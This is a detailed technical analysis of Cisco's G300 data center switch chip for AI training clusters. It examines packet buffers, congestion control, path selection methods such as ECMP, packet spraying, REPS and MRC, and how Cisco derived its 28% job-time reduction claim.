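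Cisco's white paper says that multiplane networks of 51.2 Tbps switches can reach 512,000 GPUs, about four times the two-layer limit of 131,072. It doesn't explain the difference, but Nvidia quotes the same total for Rubin GPUs with 102.4 Tbps switches, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Multiplane Network Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Nvidia's design uses eight planes and four "rails". Each rail is a separate network connecting GPUs that have the same position in their servers, such as the first GPU in each. Four rails of 131,072 GPUs make 524,288. Data moving between rails can first cross the faster scale-up network between neighboring GPUs.

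None of the four clusters that Araujo and colleagues describe uses Cisco switches. Cisco could still sell to such operators, because the G200 already supports OpenAI's chosen routing method, in which the sender writes the whole route into each packet. For a cluster with 800 Gbps per GPU, the G300 would let operators build four planes instead of eight, halving the number of switches and the number of links to each NIC.

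## The shared packet buffer and sudden bursts of traffic

A network can have plenty of bandwidth overall and still overload a single port. If 16 GPUs each send 400 Gbps to the same GPU, the switch receives 6.4 Tbps for a port that can send only 400 Gbps. Engineers call this incast. Adding spine switches does not help, because the bottleneck is the last link, from the leaf switch to the receiving GPU.

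Incast is older than AI training. In *Optimize Real-World Throughput with Cisco Silicon One*, Iny gives the example of a search query that one server passes to many others, which all send back their results at nearly the same moment. In AI clusters, the risk depends on the collective operation. A ring all-reduce mostly avoids incast because each GPU receives data from only one neighbor. In an all-to-all exchange, many GPUs can easily send to the same one at once.

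The extra packets wait in the switch's buffer. If the burst ends before the buffer fills, they are only delayed. Otherwise, the switch has to drop packets or make its neighbors stop sending.

### Dropping, pausing and slowing down

AI clusters usually move data by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network interface card (NIC) writes into another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE) is the version for Ethernet networks. *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (Sohan, Spada and colleagues, 2026) calls it the dominant open standard in AI clusters.

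Standard RoCE handles packet loss inefficiently because the sender has to resend the missing packet and everything it sent after it. If a 400 Gbps sender receives notice of a loss after 10 microseconds, it has to resend about 125 additional packets of 4,000 bytes.

Many operators therefore try to prevent losses with priority flow control (PFC). When packets from a neighboring switch or NIC take up too much of the buffer, the switch signals that neighbor to pause. Ethernet has eight priority levels, and a pause stops traffic at only one of them.

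Explicit congestion notification (ECN) is gentler. When a queue grows too long, the switch marks some of the packets in it. The receiver reports the marks to the sender, which slows down. Operators often use both methods, so that ECN slows the senders before PFC has to stop them. But the warning takes time to reach the senders. In the example with 16 senders, data arrives 6 Tbps faster than it can leave, so a delay of 10 microseconds would let 7.5 megabytes (MB) pile up before any of them slows down.

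The G300 supports packet trimming, which Cisco also added to older Silicon One chips. The switch drops only a packet's data and forwards the header ahead of other traffic. According to its data sheet, the G300 can also return the header directly to the sender instead of through the receiver.

### How a pause spreads

PFC prevents losses, but it can also stop traffic that has nothing to do with the incast. Suppose many GPUs send to GPU A, which is connected to leaf 1:

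1. Packets for GPU A fill the space that leaf 1 allows for traffic from spine 1, so leaf 1 tells spine 1 to pause.
2. Spine 1 stops sending to leaf 1. This also holds up packets for GPU B on the same leaf, although GPU B's port is free.
3. Packets for leaf 1 now pile up in spine 1, which tells leaf 2 to pause.
4. Leaf 2 stops sending to spine 1. This holds up packets for GPU C on leaf 3, which has no part in the incast.

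Engineers call this head-of-line blocking. Araujo and colleagues warn that it lets one collective operation delay another. They add that PFC fits poorly with packet spraying, which sends one flow's packets over many paths. The flow reaches the last leaf over hundreds of paths, so the leaf may have to pause many links to stop it.

The G300 supports a priority flow control (PFC) watchdog, which guards against pauses that last too long. A bigger buffer delays the first pause, because the switch can hold more packets before it has to send one. In the G300's data sheet, Cisco promises fewer of these pauses.

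### One pool or several slices

The G300's buffer holds 252 MB, and a packet from any port can use any free part of it. At the chip's full rate of 102.4 Tbps, that is only about 20 microseconds of traffic. But in an incast, most ports are not congested, and the overloaded port can use the space they don't need. With 16 senders at 400 Gbps, the buffer takes about 336 microseconds to fill. Each sender can send 16.8 MB in that time, so the switch can absorb bursts of up to 16.8 MB per sender.

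If the same memory were split into four slices and the port could use only one, that slice would fill in 84 microseconds, and the limit per sender would fall to 4.2 MB.

These are best cases for both designs. Switches usually stop a single queue from taking all the memory, so that there is room for a second burst. The G300 does this with dynamic thresholds. Under one common rule, a queue can grow only as large as the memory still free. A single queue would then stop growing at 126 MB, which it would reach after 168 microseconds.

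Cisco describes several forms of slicing, in which groups of output ports, groups of input ports or combinations of the two share a pool. With four pools for input ports, a burst can use anywhere from 25% to 100% of the memory depending on which ports it comes through, so an operator can't easily plan for how much will be available.

Broadcom's first Tomahawk chip split its 16 MB packet buffer into four parts of 4 MB, according to a reader's question and the reply in *Broadcom Tomahawk 101* (2015). In tests by Tolly (2016), the size of the burst the chip could absorb varied up to sixfold between scenarios. A competing chip from Mellanox, which Nvidia later bought, held more than ten times as many packets in a burst. Broadcom has written that a switch's ability to absorb bursts depends on the buffer's architecture as well as its size.

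A large buffer cannot make the overloaded link faster. The 16 senders' data would take about 5.4 milliseconds to pass through a 400 Gbps port even if the buffer were unlimited. A packet that joins the end of a 252 MB queue waits 5 milliseconds, about a thousand times as long as a normal trip through the cluster, so urgent messages need a separate queue.

### Why longer cables need more memory

PFC works only if the switch keeps some memory free for packets that are already on their way. Over 250 meters of fiber, a pause message takes 1.25 microseconds to reach the sender, and the data already in the cable keeps arriving for another 1.25 microseconds. In those 2.5 microseconds, an 800 Gbps link delivers 250 kilobytes (KB), so the switch must reserve at least that much for each such port. In practice, it needs slightly more because the sender takes time to react.

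Cisco used 250-meter cables between leaves and spines in the more realistic of its March simulations. Each spine in the 8,192-GPU version has 128 ports of 800 Gbps, so PFC would need 32 MB in reserve, or 13% of the buffer. If all the cables were 2 kilometers long, the reserve would be 256 MB, more than the G300's whole buffer. Supermicro's *datasheet SSE T8264* (2026) lists a setting that adjusts the RoCE buffer to the length of each cable, which avoids reserving extra memory for short ones.

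Cisco also has a more general rule that links buffer size to distance. Iny wrote that a data center switch needs at most its total bandwidth multiplied by the average round-trip time, and called 32 microseconds a modest round trip. At that figure, a 25.6 Tbps switch would need about 100 MB and the G300 would need 410 MB, far more than its 252 MB. Even at 16 microseconds, Iny's minimum for a small network, the G300 would need 205 MB. The rule is very cautious, since it assumes that all traffic goes to one port, and faster links shorten the round trip somewhat. Still, by Cisco's earlier standard, the G300's buffer is not especially large for a chip this fast.

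### The 2.5x claim

Cisco says the G300 can absorb bursts up to 2.5 times as large as "industry alternatives" can, but doesn't name any. If the claim refers to the size of the buffer, the competing chip would have about 101 MB. No published figure for the main competitors at this speed is that low:

| Chip | Speed | Buffer | Traffic held at full speed | G300's buffer compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
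| Cisco G300 | 102.4 Tbps | 252 MB | 20 microseconds | – |
| Broadcom Tomahawk 6 | 102.4 Tbps | 267 MB | 21 microseconds | 0.94 times |
| Nvidia Spectrum-6 | 102.4 Tbps | 256 MB | 20 microseconds | 0.98 times |
| Broadcom Tomahawk 5 | 51.2 Tbps | 165 MB | 26 microseconds | 1.5 times |
| Nvidia Spectrum-4 | 51.2 Tbps | 160 MB | 25 microseconds | 1.6 times |

The Tomahawk 6 figure comes from Arista's *7060XE7 Series 1600G Data Center Switches*, and Supermicro gives the same number for its own switch. The Tomahawk 5 figure is from Arista's *7060X6 Series Quick Look* (2024).

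Nvidia's Spectrum-6 manual is inconsistent, listing 256 MB per chip in the specification tables but 160 MB in the introduction. The older Spectrum-4 has 160 MB, so Nvidia may have copied the lower number from an earlier manual. Even if 160 MB is correct, the G300's buffer is only 1.6 times as large.

Cisco's claim of a 2.5-fold advantage could refer to the part of the buffer that one burst can use, rather than the total. If so, a burst could fill only 38% of the Tomahawk 6's buffer. But Arista's *7060XE7 Series Quick Look* calls that buffer "fully-shared", and Nvidia uses the same term for its own.

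Iny warned that manufacturers use the word "shared" for designs with very different restrictions, so these descriptions don't settle the question. A burst test like Tolly's on current chips would settle it, but Cisco hasn't published one or explained how it arrived at the 2.5 figure.

The Arista and Supermicro documents date from June and July 2026, so Cisco may have relied on an estimate when it made the claim in February. In March, Cisco went further and credited the G300 with "the industry's largest packet buffers", but the Tomahawk 6 and Cisco's own P200 both have larger ones. According to published figures, the G300's buffer is about the same size as those of its direct competitors, and Cisco has not shown that it handles bursts better.

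### Controlling bursts from the endpoints

OpenAI, Microsoft and their partners dealt with incast mainly in the NICs. Their MRC protocol turns PFC off and tolerates occasional packet loss at switches. The receiver reports which packets have arrived, so the sender resends only the missing ones. Every packet carries the memory address where its data belongs, so the NIC can store it immediately even if earlier packets are missing. Trimming speeds up recovery and helps the sender distinguish congestion from a broken link.

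MRC also limits how much data each sender can have in transit. Sohan and colleagues describe a congestion window, a cap on data sent but not yet confirmed by the receiver. The window shrinks when ECN marks arrive or packets take longer to get through.

With a round trip of 10 microseconds, a 400 Gbps sender needs only roughly 500 KB in transit to keep its link busy. If each sender's window is that size, 16 senders can have at most 8 MB in transit, about 3% of the G300's buffer. With 256 senders the total is 128 MB, about half the buffer, and with 1,000 it is 500 MB, more than the buffer can hold. Good endpoint control therefore makes a large buffer unnecessary for small incasts. In very large ones, the first wave can arrive before any sender can react, so the switch needs either more memory or trimming.

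Araujo and colleagues have used this approach in training jobs on tens of thousands of GPUs. In a job on 75,000 GPUs, losses fell within a couple of minutes of the start to well below one packet per second per NIC. At 800 Gbps, a loss of one packet per second would be one packet in 25 million. This is strong evidence that a large cluster can run without PFC.

It is weaker evidence against large buffers, because one of the companies' clusters uses the Tomahawk 5, which has more memory relative to its speed than the G300, and the companies did not report what happens with a smaller buffer. Still, chip makers have been reducing buffers relative to speed for years. The first Tomahawk could hold about 40 microseconds of traffic at its full rate of 3.2 Tbps, twice as many microseconds as today's 102.4 Tbps chips can hold at theirs. Memory takes up scarce space on the chip, so faster switches have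 to rely more on the endpoints.

Cisco's argument is stronger for customers who keep their existing NICs. MRC endpoints cannot communicate with standard RoCE endpoints, so an operator has to change both ends of a connection to use MRC. In a standard RoCE network, a large shared buffer can reduce pauses without changing the servers. The G300 supports PFC, ECN and trimming, so a customer can start with standard RoCE and move to a protocol like MRC later. Cisco also credits the buffer with 33% more throughput in simulations, but has published few details about how it reached that figure.

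### Links between data centers

Over long distances, even good endpoints react too slowly. On the 1,000-kilometer links that the P200 supports, a congestion warning takes about 10 milliseconds to slow the incoming traffic. In that time, just two 400 Gbps senders sharing one 400 Gbps port build up a 500 MB backlog, twice the G300's entire buffer.

PFC has the same limit. An 800 Gbps link needs about 1 MB in reserve for every kilometer of fiber, so a single 252-kilometer link would use all of the G300's memory.

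This is why the P200 needs its second buffer. Off-chip memory is far larger than an on-chip buffer, but slower. Iny wrote that it could no longer keep up with all the traffic through a fast switch, so a deep-buffered chip can't send everything through it. Adding this memory to the G300 would raise its cost and power use, for little benefit inside a single building. Broadcom also uses different chips for the two jobs. TechInsights' *Tomahawk 5 Switches At 51.2Tbps* notes that the Jericho chips have deeper buffers than the Tomahawk line.

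Cisco advertises the G300 for some networks that span data centers, which is plausible over short distances. Ten 800 Gbps links between buildings 10 kilometers apart would need about 100 MB of buffer reserved for PFC. That would leave 152 MB for bursts from all the other ports.

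## How the chip chooses paths and avoids failed links

A packet for a GPU on another leaf can go through any spine, so the first leaf it enters has to choose one. If the leaf chooses badly, some links overflow while others have spare capacity. The G300 supports several ways of choosing, each of which fixes a weakness of a simpler one.

### Equal-cost multipath

In equal-cost multipath (ECMP), the switch takes five values from a packet's headers: the source and destination addresses, two port numbers and the protocol. A hash function turns them into a number that selects the path. All packets of one connection, or flow, have the same five values, so they take the same path and arrive in order.

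The hash takes no account of how busy each path is. Suppose a leaf has four flows of 400 Gbps and four paths that can each carry 400 Gbps. ECMP might distribute them like this:

| Path | Flows | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 400 Gbps |
| 2 | D | 400 Gbps |
| 3 | A and C | 800 Gbps |
| 4 | none | 0 |

Flows A and C get only 200 Gbps each, so a 100-megabyte block takes 4 milliseconds instead of 2. The whole exchange then takes twice as long, even though path 4 is idle.

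Results like this are normal. If the hash works like a random choice, only 24 of the 256 possible ways to assign the flows (9%) give each flow its own path. In about 20% of the 256, three or all four flows share one path. AI training has a few very large flows, so the differences in load between paths do not average out. At a Tech Field Day presentation, Cisco's Paresh Gupta gave the example of one link at 105% of its capacity while another was at 60%.

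Operators can split each transfer into several connections, so the hash has more, smaller flows to distribute. Araujo and colleagues tested this with standard RoCE on 64 GPUs. In a ring all-reduce, a single connection per transfer generally reached only half of the possible throughput. Splitting transfers increased throughput, but using more than eight connections added little.

The G300 also lets operators assign flows to paths themselves, which Cisco calls static pinning. This works well only if they know the traffic in advance.

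### Flowlet switching

With flowlet switching, a flow can change paths whenever it pauses. If the pause is long enough, packets sent after it cannot overtake the earlier ones, so all the packets still arrive in order.

But large AI transfers rarely pause. At 400 Gbps, a NIC sends a 4,000-byte packet every 80 nanoseconds, and a 100-megabyte block is 25,000 such packets without a gap. Two such flows on the same path may stay there until one of them ends. In simulations reported in *REPS* (Bonato, Kabbani and colleagues, 2024), flowlet switching generally did worse than methods that choose a path for each packet, even when it required a pause of only half a round trip.

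### Random packet spraying

Random packet spraying chooses a new path for every packet. In the example above, each flow would send about a quarter of its packets over each path, and all four paths would carry about 400 Gbps.

Spraying can make packets arrive out of order. If packet 1 waits in a queue and packet 2 takes an empty path, packet 2 arrives first. A standard RoCE NIC treats the gap as a lost packet, so spraying needs NICs that accept packets in any order.

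Random choices are also uneven over short periods. When a switch picks a port at random for each of eight packets, an average of 2.7 of its eight ports get none. Those ports lose sending time they cannot make up, while queues grow at the others. Bonato and colleagues show mathematically that at full load these queues would grow without limit. In practice, the senders slow down first, which reduces throughput. In simulations of healthy networks, Bonato and colleagues' method, which reuses paths that have worked well, was up to 25% faster than random spraying.

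The difference is larger when paths are unequal. In one simulation with a link at half speed, random spraying kept sending that link a full share of the packets and took 1,400 microseconds to finish, while the adaptive method took 799 microseconds.

### Cisco's three kinds of awareness

The G300 can also choose a path for each packet, but it uses information about the network to do so. In the February version of its white paper, Cisco (2026) called this packet spraying too. The March version calls it "per packet link selection". It has three parts:

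- **Local congestion awareness:** the leaf compares the queues for its own links to the spines and prefers the short ones.
- **Topology awareness:** switches exchange messages about failed links, so the leaf knows which spines can still reach the destination.
- **Fabric-level congestion awareness:** switches also share information about congestion, so the leaf can avoid a busy link beyond the spine.

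Cisco combines the congestion signals for each path instead of tracking every flow, which saves a lot of memory. In the 8,192-GPU example, a leaf has 2,016 paths to other leaves (63 leaves through 32 spines each), but its 128 GPUs could form more than a million pairs with the 8,064 GPUs on other leaves.

The G300 data sheet mentions signals that take less than a round trip, so news of congestion can reach the leaf switch before a reply from the receiver could. Cisco has not published how often switches send these signals or how the leaf weighs them against its own queues.

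The chip can also respond to links that still work but are getting worse. According to Cisco's post on Intelligent Packet Flow, the company's name for its wider traffic control system, the hardware monitors transmission errors and can move traffic before a link starts losing packets.

### One packet and one failed link

Cisco's larger simulated cluster has 128 leaves and 64 spines, with one link between each leaf and each spine. Suppose the link from spine 7 to leaf 40 fails, and a GPU on leaf 1 sends a packet to one on leaf 40. Cisco has not described every step, but the process probably works roughly like this:

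1. Spine 7 detects the failure and notifies the leaves that it can no longer reach leaf 40.
2. Leaf 1 marks that path as unusable. It can still use spine 7 to reach the other 126 leaves.
3. When the packet arrives, leaf 1 looks up its destination and finds 64 possible spines. It rules out spine 7.
4. It compares congestion on the remaining 63 paths, including its own queues, and sends the packet over one of the best.

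Here is how four of the spines might look to leaf 1:

| Spine | Link from spine to leaf 40 | Leaf 1's queue for this spine | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Failed | Empty | Rule out |
| 12 | Congested | Short | Avoid |
| 23 | Free | Long | Avoid |
| 51 | Free | Short | Use |

Random spraying would send one packet in 64 to spine 7, where it would be stuck. Local awareness alone would not help either, because leaf 1's link to spine 7 still works and, in this example, has the shortest queue.

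In the 8,192-GPU cluster, each leaf has two links to each spine, so a single failure halves a path's capacity instead of cutting it off. If one of the links between spine 7 and leaf 40 fails while leaf 40's GPUs are receiving data at their full 51.2 Tbps, random spraying still sends 1.6 Tbps through spine 7, but the remaining link can carry only 0.8 Tbps. Transfers have to wait for their slowest packets, so losing one of leaf 40's 64 links could double the time of an exchange. If the other leaves are notified of the failure and send less through spine 7, the loss is only about 2%.

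Topology awareness cannot prevent the loss of packets already on their way to the failed link. It also cannot help if the link between leaf 40 and the GPU fails, because a single network has no other path to that GPU.

### Traffic that has to stay on one path

Some traffic cannot use spraying. Older RoCE NICs need packets in order, and Cisco recommends fixed paths for long links between data centers. Ultra Ethernet also has an ordered mode. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) explains that some scientific software needs this mode to match messages correctly, and that simple storage devices that cannot handle more complex protocols may need it too.

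Fixed traffic takes up an uneven share of the links, and random spraying does not adjust for it. In Cisco's simulations with mixed traffic, 12.5% of the total was fixed. According to a diagram in the February white paper, it filled 32 uplinks to 50% on each of 32 leaves. Each leaf has 64 uplinks, so if such a leaf sends at its full rate, the loads are:

| Uplinks | Fixed traffic | Total with random spraying | Total with ideal balancing |
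|---|---|---|---|
| 32 with fixed traffic | 50% | 125% | 100% |
| 32 without | 0% | 75% | 100% |

Random spraying adds traffic equal to 75% of capacity to every link, but half of the links have only 50% free. The sprayed transfers therefore take about 1.5 times as long, even though the leaf has enough total capacity. Cisco puts the two kinds of traffic in separate queues, which keeps one from blocking the other but does not add bandwidth.

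A leaf with local awareness can detect which of its uplinks are busy and send more packets over the others. But the fixed traffic also loads the links from the spines down to other leaves, and the first leaf has no queues on those links to observe. Fabric-level awareness helps most in this situation, and it did better than local awareness alone in Cisco's simulations of mixed traffic.

### Is it 100,000 times faster?

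Cisco claims in its launch post that the G300 reacts to congestion or faults "100,000x faster than software-based tuning". In the white paper, it claims that the chip *detects* faults 100,000 times faster than "traditional mechanisms". Detection is only the first step in reacting, since the other switches still have to receive the news and choose new paths. Cisco doesn't name a specific product or method for comparison in either document.

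The white paper says that the G300 isolates faults within microseconds. If it takes 5 microseconds, the slower method would take half a second, which is 100,000 times as long. A conventional network could take that long. Bonato and colleagues put the time to remove a failed link from ECMP at several milliseconds or more, and their test network could take hundreds of milliseconds. But compared with a network that needs 10 milliseconds, the G300 would be only 2,000 times faster.

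The amount of data at risk shows how much the speed matters. An 800 Gbps link carries 100 kilobytes per microsecond, so if senders do not slow down, the following amounts head for a failed link before traffic moves elsewhere:

| Reaction time | Data sent toward the failed link |
|---|---|
| 5 microseconds | 0.5 MB |
| 50 microseconds | 5 MB |
| 10 milliseconds | 1 GB |
| 500 milliseconds | 50 GB |

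Most of the benefit comes from reacting to a failed link in less than a millisecond, which NICs can also do. Araujo and colleagues say that MRC avoids a failed path within a few tens of microseconds, and Bonato and colleagues report less than 100 microseconds for their method. The G300 may be about 10 times faster. For a transfer that takes 2 milliseconds, reacting in 5 microseconds instead of 50 saves at most about 2%, and only when a link fails.

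Fast reactions are probably more useful against congestion than against link failures, because congestion happens all the time and can disappear within microseconds. A spine switch can signal a leaf switch over a single cable, while a NIC usually has to wait for a reply from the receiver. Cisco has not published a measured reaction time for either congestion or failures.

### Letting the NIC choose

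Ultra Ethernet and MRC move the choice of path to the sender's NIC. In Ultra Ethernet, the NIC adds a number called an entropy value to each packet. The switches include this value in their ECMP hash, so changing it will probably change the path. The switches need only ECMP and basic ECN, so this works with equipment from many makers.

The NIC has no information about which path a value maps to, and two values can map to the same path. With four paths, the chance of this is 25%, as Hoefler and colleagues note. They recommend that NICs track the state of their paths when ordered traffic shares the network, but the specification leaves the method to each manufacturer.

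One method it cites is REPS (recycled entropy packet spraying), which Bonato and colleagues developed. The receiver returns each packet's entropy value with its acknowledgment. The sender reuses the value if the packet met no congestion and discards it otherwise. When a path seems to have failed, the sender stops trying new values and reuses only those that recently worked. REPS uses about 25 bytes of memory per connection.

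REPS was also tested on real NICs with 100 Gbps links. When one of four links between leaves and spines ran at half speed, random spraying left the other three half empty, while REPS came within 5% of the ideal throughput. In a simulation where 10% of the traffic used ECMP, REPS moved its own packets away from that traffic, so a NIC can also adapt to traffic on fixed paths without help from the switches.

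MRC gives the sender more control. Each connection typically starts with 128 to 256 paths. If a packet comes back with a congestion mark, the NIC skips that path for a while. If a packet is lost, the NIC immediately stops using that path and sends test packets to find out when it works again. Sohan and colleagues' design also lets a central controller block a path, for example during repairs.

OpenAI and Microsoft combine MRC with SRv6, which puts the whole route into the packet's destination address. Each switch removes its own entry and forwards the packet to the next one. The companies turned off automatic rerouting in the switches because it interfered with MRC. After the NICs had moved traffic away from a failure, the switches would change the routes and upset the balance again.

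Araujo and colleagues report several results:

- In a test between two groups of machines, they cut 20 links between leaves and spines one after another, with little effect on throughput. They measured only about every 200 milliseconds, so the test doesn't confirm reactions within tens of microseconds.
- With 42,000 GPUs exchanging data in pairs, each NIC reached up to 92 gigabytes per second, or 92% of its maximum.
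- In the 64-GPU ring all-reduce, one MRC connection did better than 16 RoCE connections. Random losses of 0.1% had little effect on large messages, but at 1% MRC fell to about a third of the intended throughput.

The 64-GPU comparison favors MRC somewhat, because MRC used four planes and RoCE only one. RoCE also used plain ECMP, so the result does not show how MRC compares with adaptive switches like the G300.

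MRC has weaknesses too. When a link between a NIC and a leaf fails, the NICs at both ends typically take a few seconds to move all their connections to other planes. During a job on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty optical module repeatedly interrupted four such links, and throughput fell by about 25% for a minute. MRC also sends equal amounts of data over all planes, so fixed traffic on one plane can slow the others.

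### What each side gains

A leaf switch can measure the combined traffic of all its GPUs, while MRC senders choose their paths independently. The switch can also apply its existing measurements to a new connection immediately, whereas a NIC usually has to try some paths first. This head start hardly matters in training, where connections last a long time. In the job on 75,000 GPUs, each connection lost fewer than five packets in the first minute, even though the NICs had no list of broken links. The head start could matter more for short connections, such as those serving individual AI requests.

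The NIC's main advantage is that it detects whether packets arrive. During that job, a spine switch stopped forwarding packets but otherwise appeared to be working. About a quarter of the connections lost packets, 580,000 in total, until the NICs switched to other paths and throughput recovered. Cisco's method depends on switches reporting their own problems, so it might miss a fault like this one. The NIC is also the only component that can choose among separate planes.

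The G300's per-packet path selection still requires newer NICs because packets can arrive out of order. Customers with older RoCE NICs have to use ECMP, pinning or flowlets for that traffic instead. The G300 can redirect ECMP flows quickly after a failure, but large flows can still end up on the same link.

Buyers also risk becoming dependent on one supplier. Araujo and colleagues criticize earlier switch-based methods from Cisco and Broadcom as proprietary and unsuitable for networks with mixed equipment. The same criticism probably applies to the G300's fabric-level signals, because other makers' switches would have to send and interpret them.

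No published test compares Cisco's full method with MRC or REPS. In the closest comparison, Bonato and colleagues simulated REPS against an adaptive method from Nvidia in which switches use local information. The two performed equally well in one traffic pattern, but REPS performed better in another, where the best choice for one switch was not the best for the whole network. Fabric-level awareness is meant to solve this problem, so the result is better evidence about local awareness than about the complete G300.

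Cisco supports both approaches. The G300 can follow SRv6 routes, and in its post on Intelligent Packet Flow, Cisco also promises the basic functions that MRC needs. But an operator can't get the full benefit of both, because the leaf has no choice to make when the NIC specifies the whole route, and the NIC can't identify the congested path if the leaf overrides its choice. An operator that already uses MRC the way OpenAI does would therefore have little use for the G300's own path selection, and would have to judge the chip mainly on its ports, power use and price.

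## How Cisco arrived at its 28% speed-up

Cisco calculated the 28% cut in job completion time rather than measuring it on real switches. In its March white paper, Cisco first simulated how long single data exchanges take with different methods of choosing paths. It then put the results into a formula for the length of a training job. According to the formula, the job takes 128.54 minutes with random packet spraying and 92.49 minutes with the G300, 28% less. Both times assume that two links have failed and that an eighth of the traffic has to stay on fixed paths.

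### The simulated exchanges

The simulations use the two clusters described earlier, with 8,192 and 16,384 GPUs. In the smaller one, 512 groups of 16 GPUs run a ring all-reduce at almost the same time. Each GPU sends 134.4 MB, which takes 2,688 microseconds at 400 Gbps. Cisco puts the ideal CCT slightly higher, at 2,767 microseconds, probably to allow for packet headers and travel time. The overhead it reports is how far the slowest group exceeds this ideal.

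| Scenario | Traffic | Failed links | Ideal CCT (microseconds) | Overhead, random spraying | Overhead, G300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uniform | 0 | 2,767 | 4% | 2% |
| 2 | Uniform | 2 | 2,767 | 89% | 2.3% |
| 3 | Mixed | 0 | 2,784 | 48% | 2.9% |
| 4 | Mixed | 2 | 2,784 | 91% | 3.2% |
| 5 | Mixed, longer cables | 2 | 2,859 | under 50% | 3.7% |
| 6 | Mixed, longer cables, larger cluster | 16 | 2,859 | under 50% | 4.5% |

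The switches can spread all packets over all paths when traffic is uniform. In mixed traffic, 12.5% of the traffic stays on fixed paths, and Cisco's overhead figure for the G300 applies only to the other 87.5%.

The last column contains Cisco's own figures. The values in the random spraying column are estimates, because Cisco published those results as bar charts without numbers. The estimates for scenarios 3 and 4 follow from the job times, and those for 1 and 2 from the savings in microseconds that Cisco reports. For scenarios 5 and 6, the charts' scales end at 50%.

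The simulation results are believable, though limited in scope. The link loads in the previous section implied that fixed traffic would make sprayed transfers take about 1.5 times as long, and that losing one of two links on a path could double how long an exchange takes. The simulations give 1.48 times and about 1.9 times.

Cisco's description of its method includes all-to-all exchanges with 128 MB per GPU, but all six published scenarios use the ring all-reduce. A ring mostly avoids incast, so the simulations provide little evidence of how the G300 handles it.

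Scenario 6 is also hard to interpret because its heading lists 16,384 GPUs, but the text below the chart lists 8,192. The 512 groups of 16 would occupy only 8,192 GPUs, so half of a 16,384-GPU cluster would be idle. In another launch post, Cisco said the gains grow with larger clusters and more network layers. The white paper doesn't support this, because all its networks have two layers and random spraying did better in scenario 6 than in scenario 4.

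### From one exchange to a whole job

For the second part of the calculation, Cisco measured a training run of Llama 3.1-8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Each training step consisted of:

- 496.82 milliseconds of computing;
- 458.79 milliseconds of communication;
- 61.86 milliseconds of other overhead.

That makes 1,017.47 milliseconds per step, or about 91.16 minutes for the run's 5,376 steps. Cisco assumes that a slower network stretches only the communication, and by the same ratio as in the simulations:

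```
step time = computing + communication × (CCT ÷ ideal CCT) + other overhead
```

For the whole job, this comes to 50.06 minutes plus 41.11 minutes times the CCT ratio. In scenario 4, the ratio is 1.909 for random spraying and 1.032 for the G300:

- Random spraying: 50.06 + 41.11 × 1.909 = 128.54 minutes
- G300: 50.06 + 41.11 × 1.032 = 92.49 minutes

The 28% therefore does refer to the whole job. The time of a single exchange falls by more, about 46%.

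The simulated exchange is a reasonable stand-in for the real ones. Cisco trained the model with a method called ZeRO-2, in which the GPUs first add up their corrections and then pass around the updated model. A ring all-reduce has the same two steps.

Other parts of the model are less convincing. Cisco's charts in the February edition label 91 minutes as the "theoretical ideal", but that is the time of a measured run, including any network delays. Cisco doesn't say how many GPUs it used or how they were connected. If some of the 458.79 milliseconds went to transfers inside a server or to waiting for a slow GPU, different switches would not have changed that part.

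The model also applies the delay of the slowest group to every exchange. That makes sense if all 512 groups belong to one job. But many clusters run several smaller jobs at once, and two failed links would then slow only the jobs that send data across them.

### What produces the gain

With uniform traffic and no failures, the G300 hardly helps. Cisco reports that local congestion awareness saves 46 microseconds per exchange compared with random spraying. The effect on the job is:

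1. 46 microseconds is 1.66% of the ideal CCT of 2,767 microseconds.
2. 1.66% of 458.79 milliseconds is 7.6 milliseconds per step.
3. With random spraying, a step takes about 1,035 milliseconds, so the saving is 0.7%.

Over the whole job, that is 41 seconds out of about 93 minutes. Theory would predict this. According to *PRIME* (2025), a paper on another packet-spraying method, sending equal traffic over all paths is already the best strategy in a symmetric network.

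The same 46-microsecond saving cuts the overhead by 43%, from about 107 microseconds to 61. Cisco mistakenly describes this as "43% lower CCT", but a 43% cut in CCT would save more than 1,000 microseconds.

Mixed traffic makes a bigger difference. Without failures, the job takes 110.85 minutes with random spraying and 92.90 minutes with the G300, a cut of 16%, though Cisco gives 17%. The 92.90 figure may be a mistake, since it is longer than the 92.49 minutes Cisco gives for the same network with two failed links. The overhead in scenario 3 implies 92.34 minutes, which would make the cut 17%.

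This gain depends heavily on where the fixed traffic goes. Cisco put all of it on half of the uplinks of half of the leaves. If the same traffic were spread evenly, it would take up 12.5% of every link, and random spraying would have no busy links to avoid. Real fixed traffic is rarely that even, but it may be less concentrated than in Cisco's test.

The failed links matter most. Two failures affect only 0.05% of the 4,096 links between leaves and spines in the 8,192-GPU cluster, yet they nearly double the CCT with random spraying. Even with uniform traffic, the failures raise the job time to about 128 minutes, which is enough on its own to produce a 28% gain.

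Cisco's figures for scenario 2 also show which of the G300's features helps:

| Path selection, uniform traffic, two failed links | Job time |
|---|---|
| Random spraying | 128 minutes |
| Local congestion awareness | 110 minutes |
| Random spraying with topology awareness | 93 minutes |
| Local congestion awareness with topology awareness | 92 minutes |

The first and third times come from putting the simulated overheads into Cisco's formula. The 110 minutes comes from a label on the chart in the February edition. Once the leaf switches have data on which links have failed, even random spraying comes within 4% of the ideal CCT. If they also measure congestion, the job gets less than 1% shorter.

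An operator could get much of this benefit without a G300. If one of the two links between a spine and a leaf fails, the operator can switch off the other. Ordinary routing then avoids that spine for traffic to that leaf, and the leaf loses 2 of its 64 uplinks, or about 3% of its capacity. Another common option is weighted load balancing, which sends less traffic over paths with less capacity.

Cisco also assumes that both links stay broken for the whole job. If they were broken for only a tenth of the steps, the gain would be about 18% with mixed traffic and 4% with uniform traffic. *PRIME* says that modern switches can detect a failure and recover in less than a millisecond, an interruption too short to affect job times much. But if the switches still spread traffic badly after that, the job keeps running slowly until someone repairs the link.

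Faulty links sometimes stay in service during repairs, as at OpenAI, so Cisco's scenario is possible. But in that scenario, the fault lasts and the switches never adjust to it.

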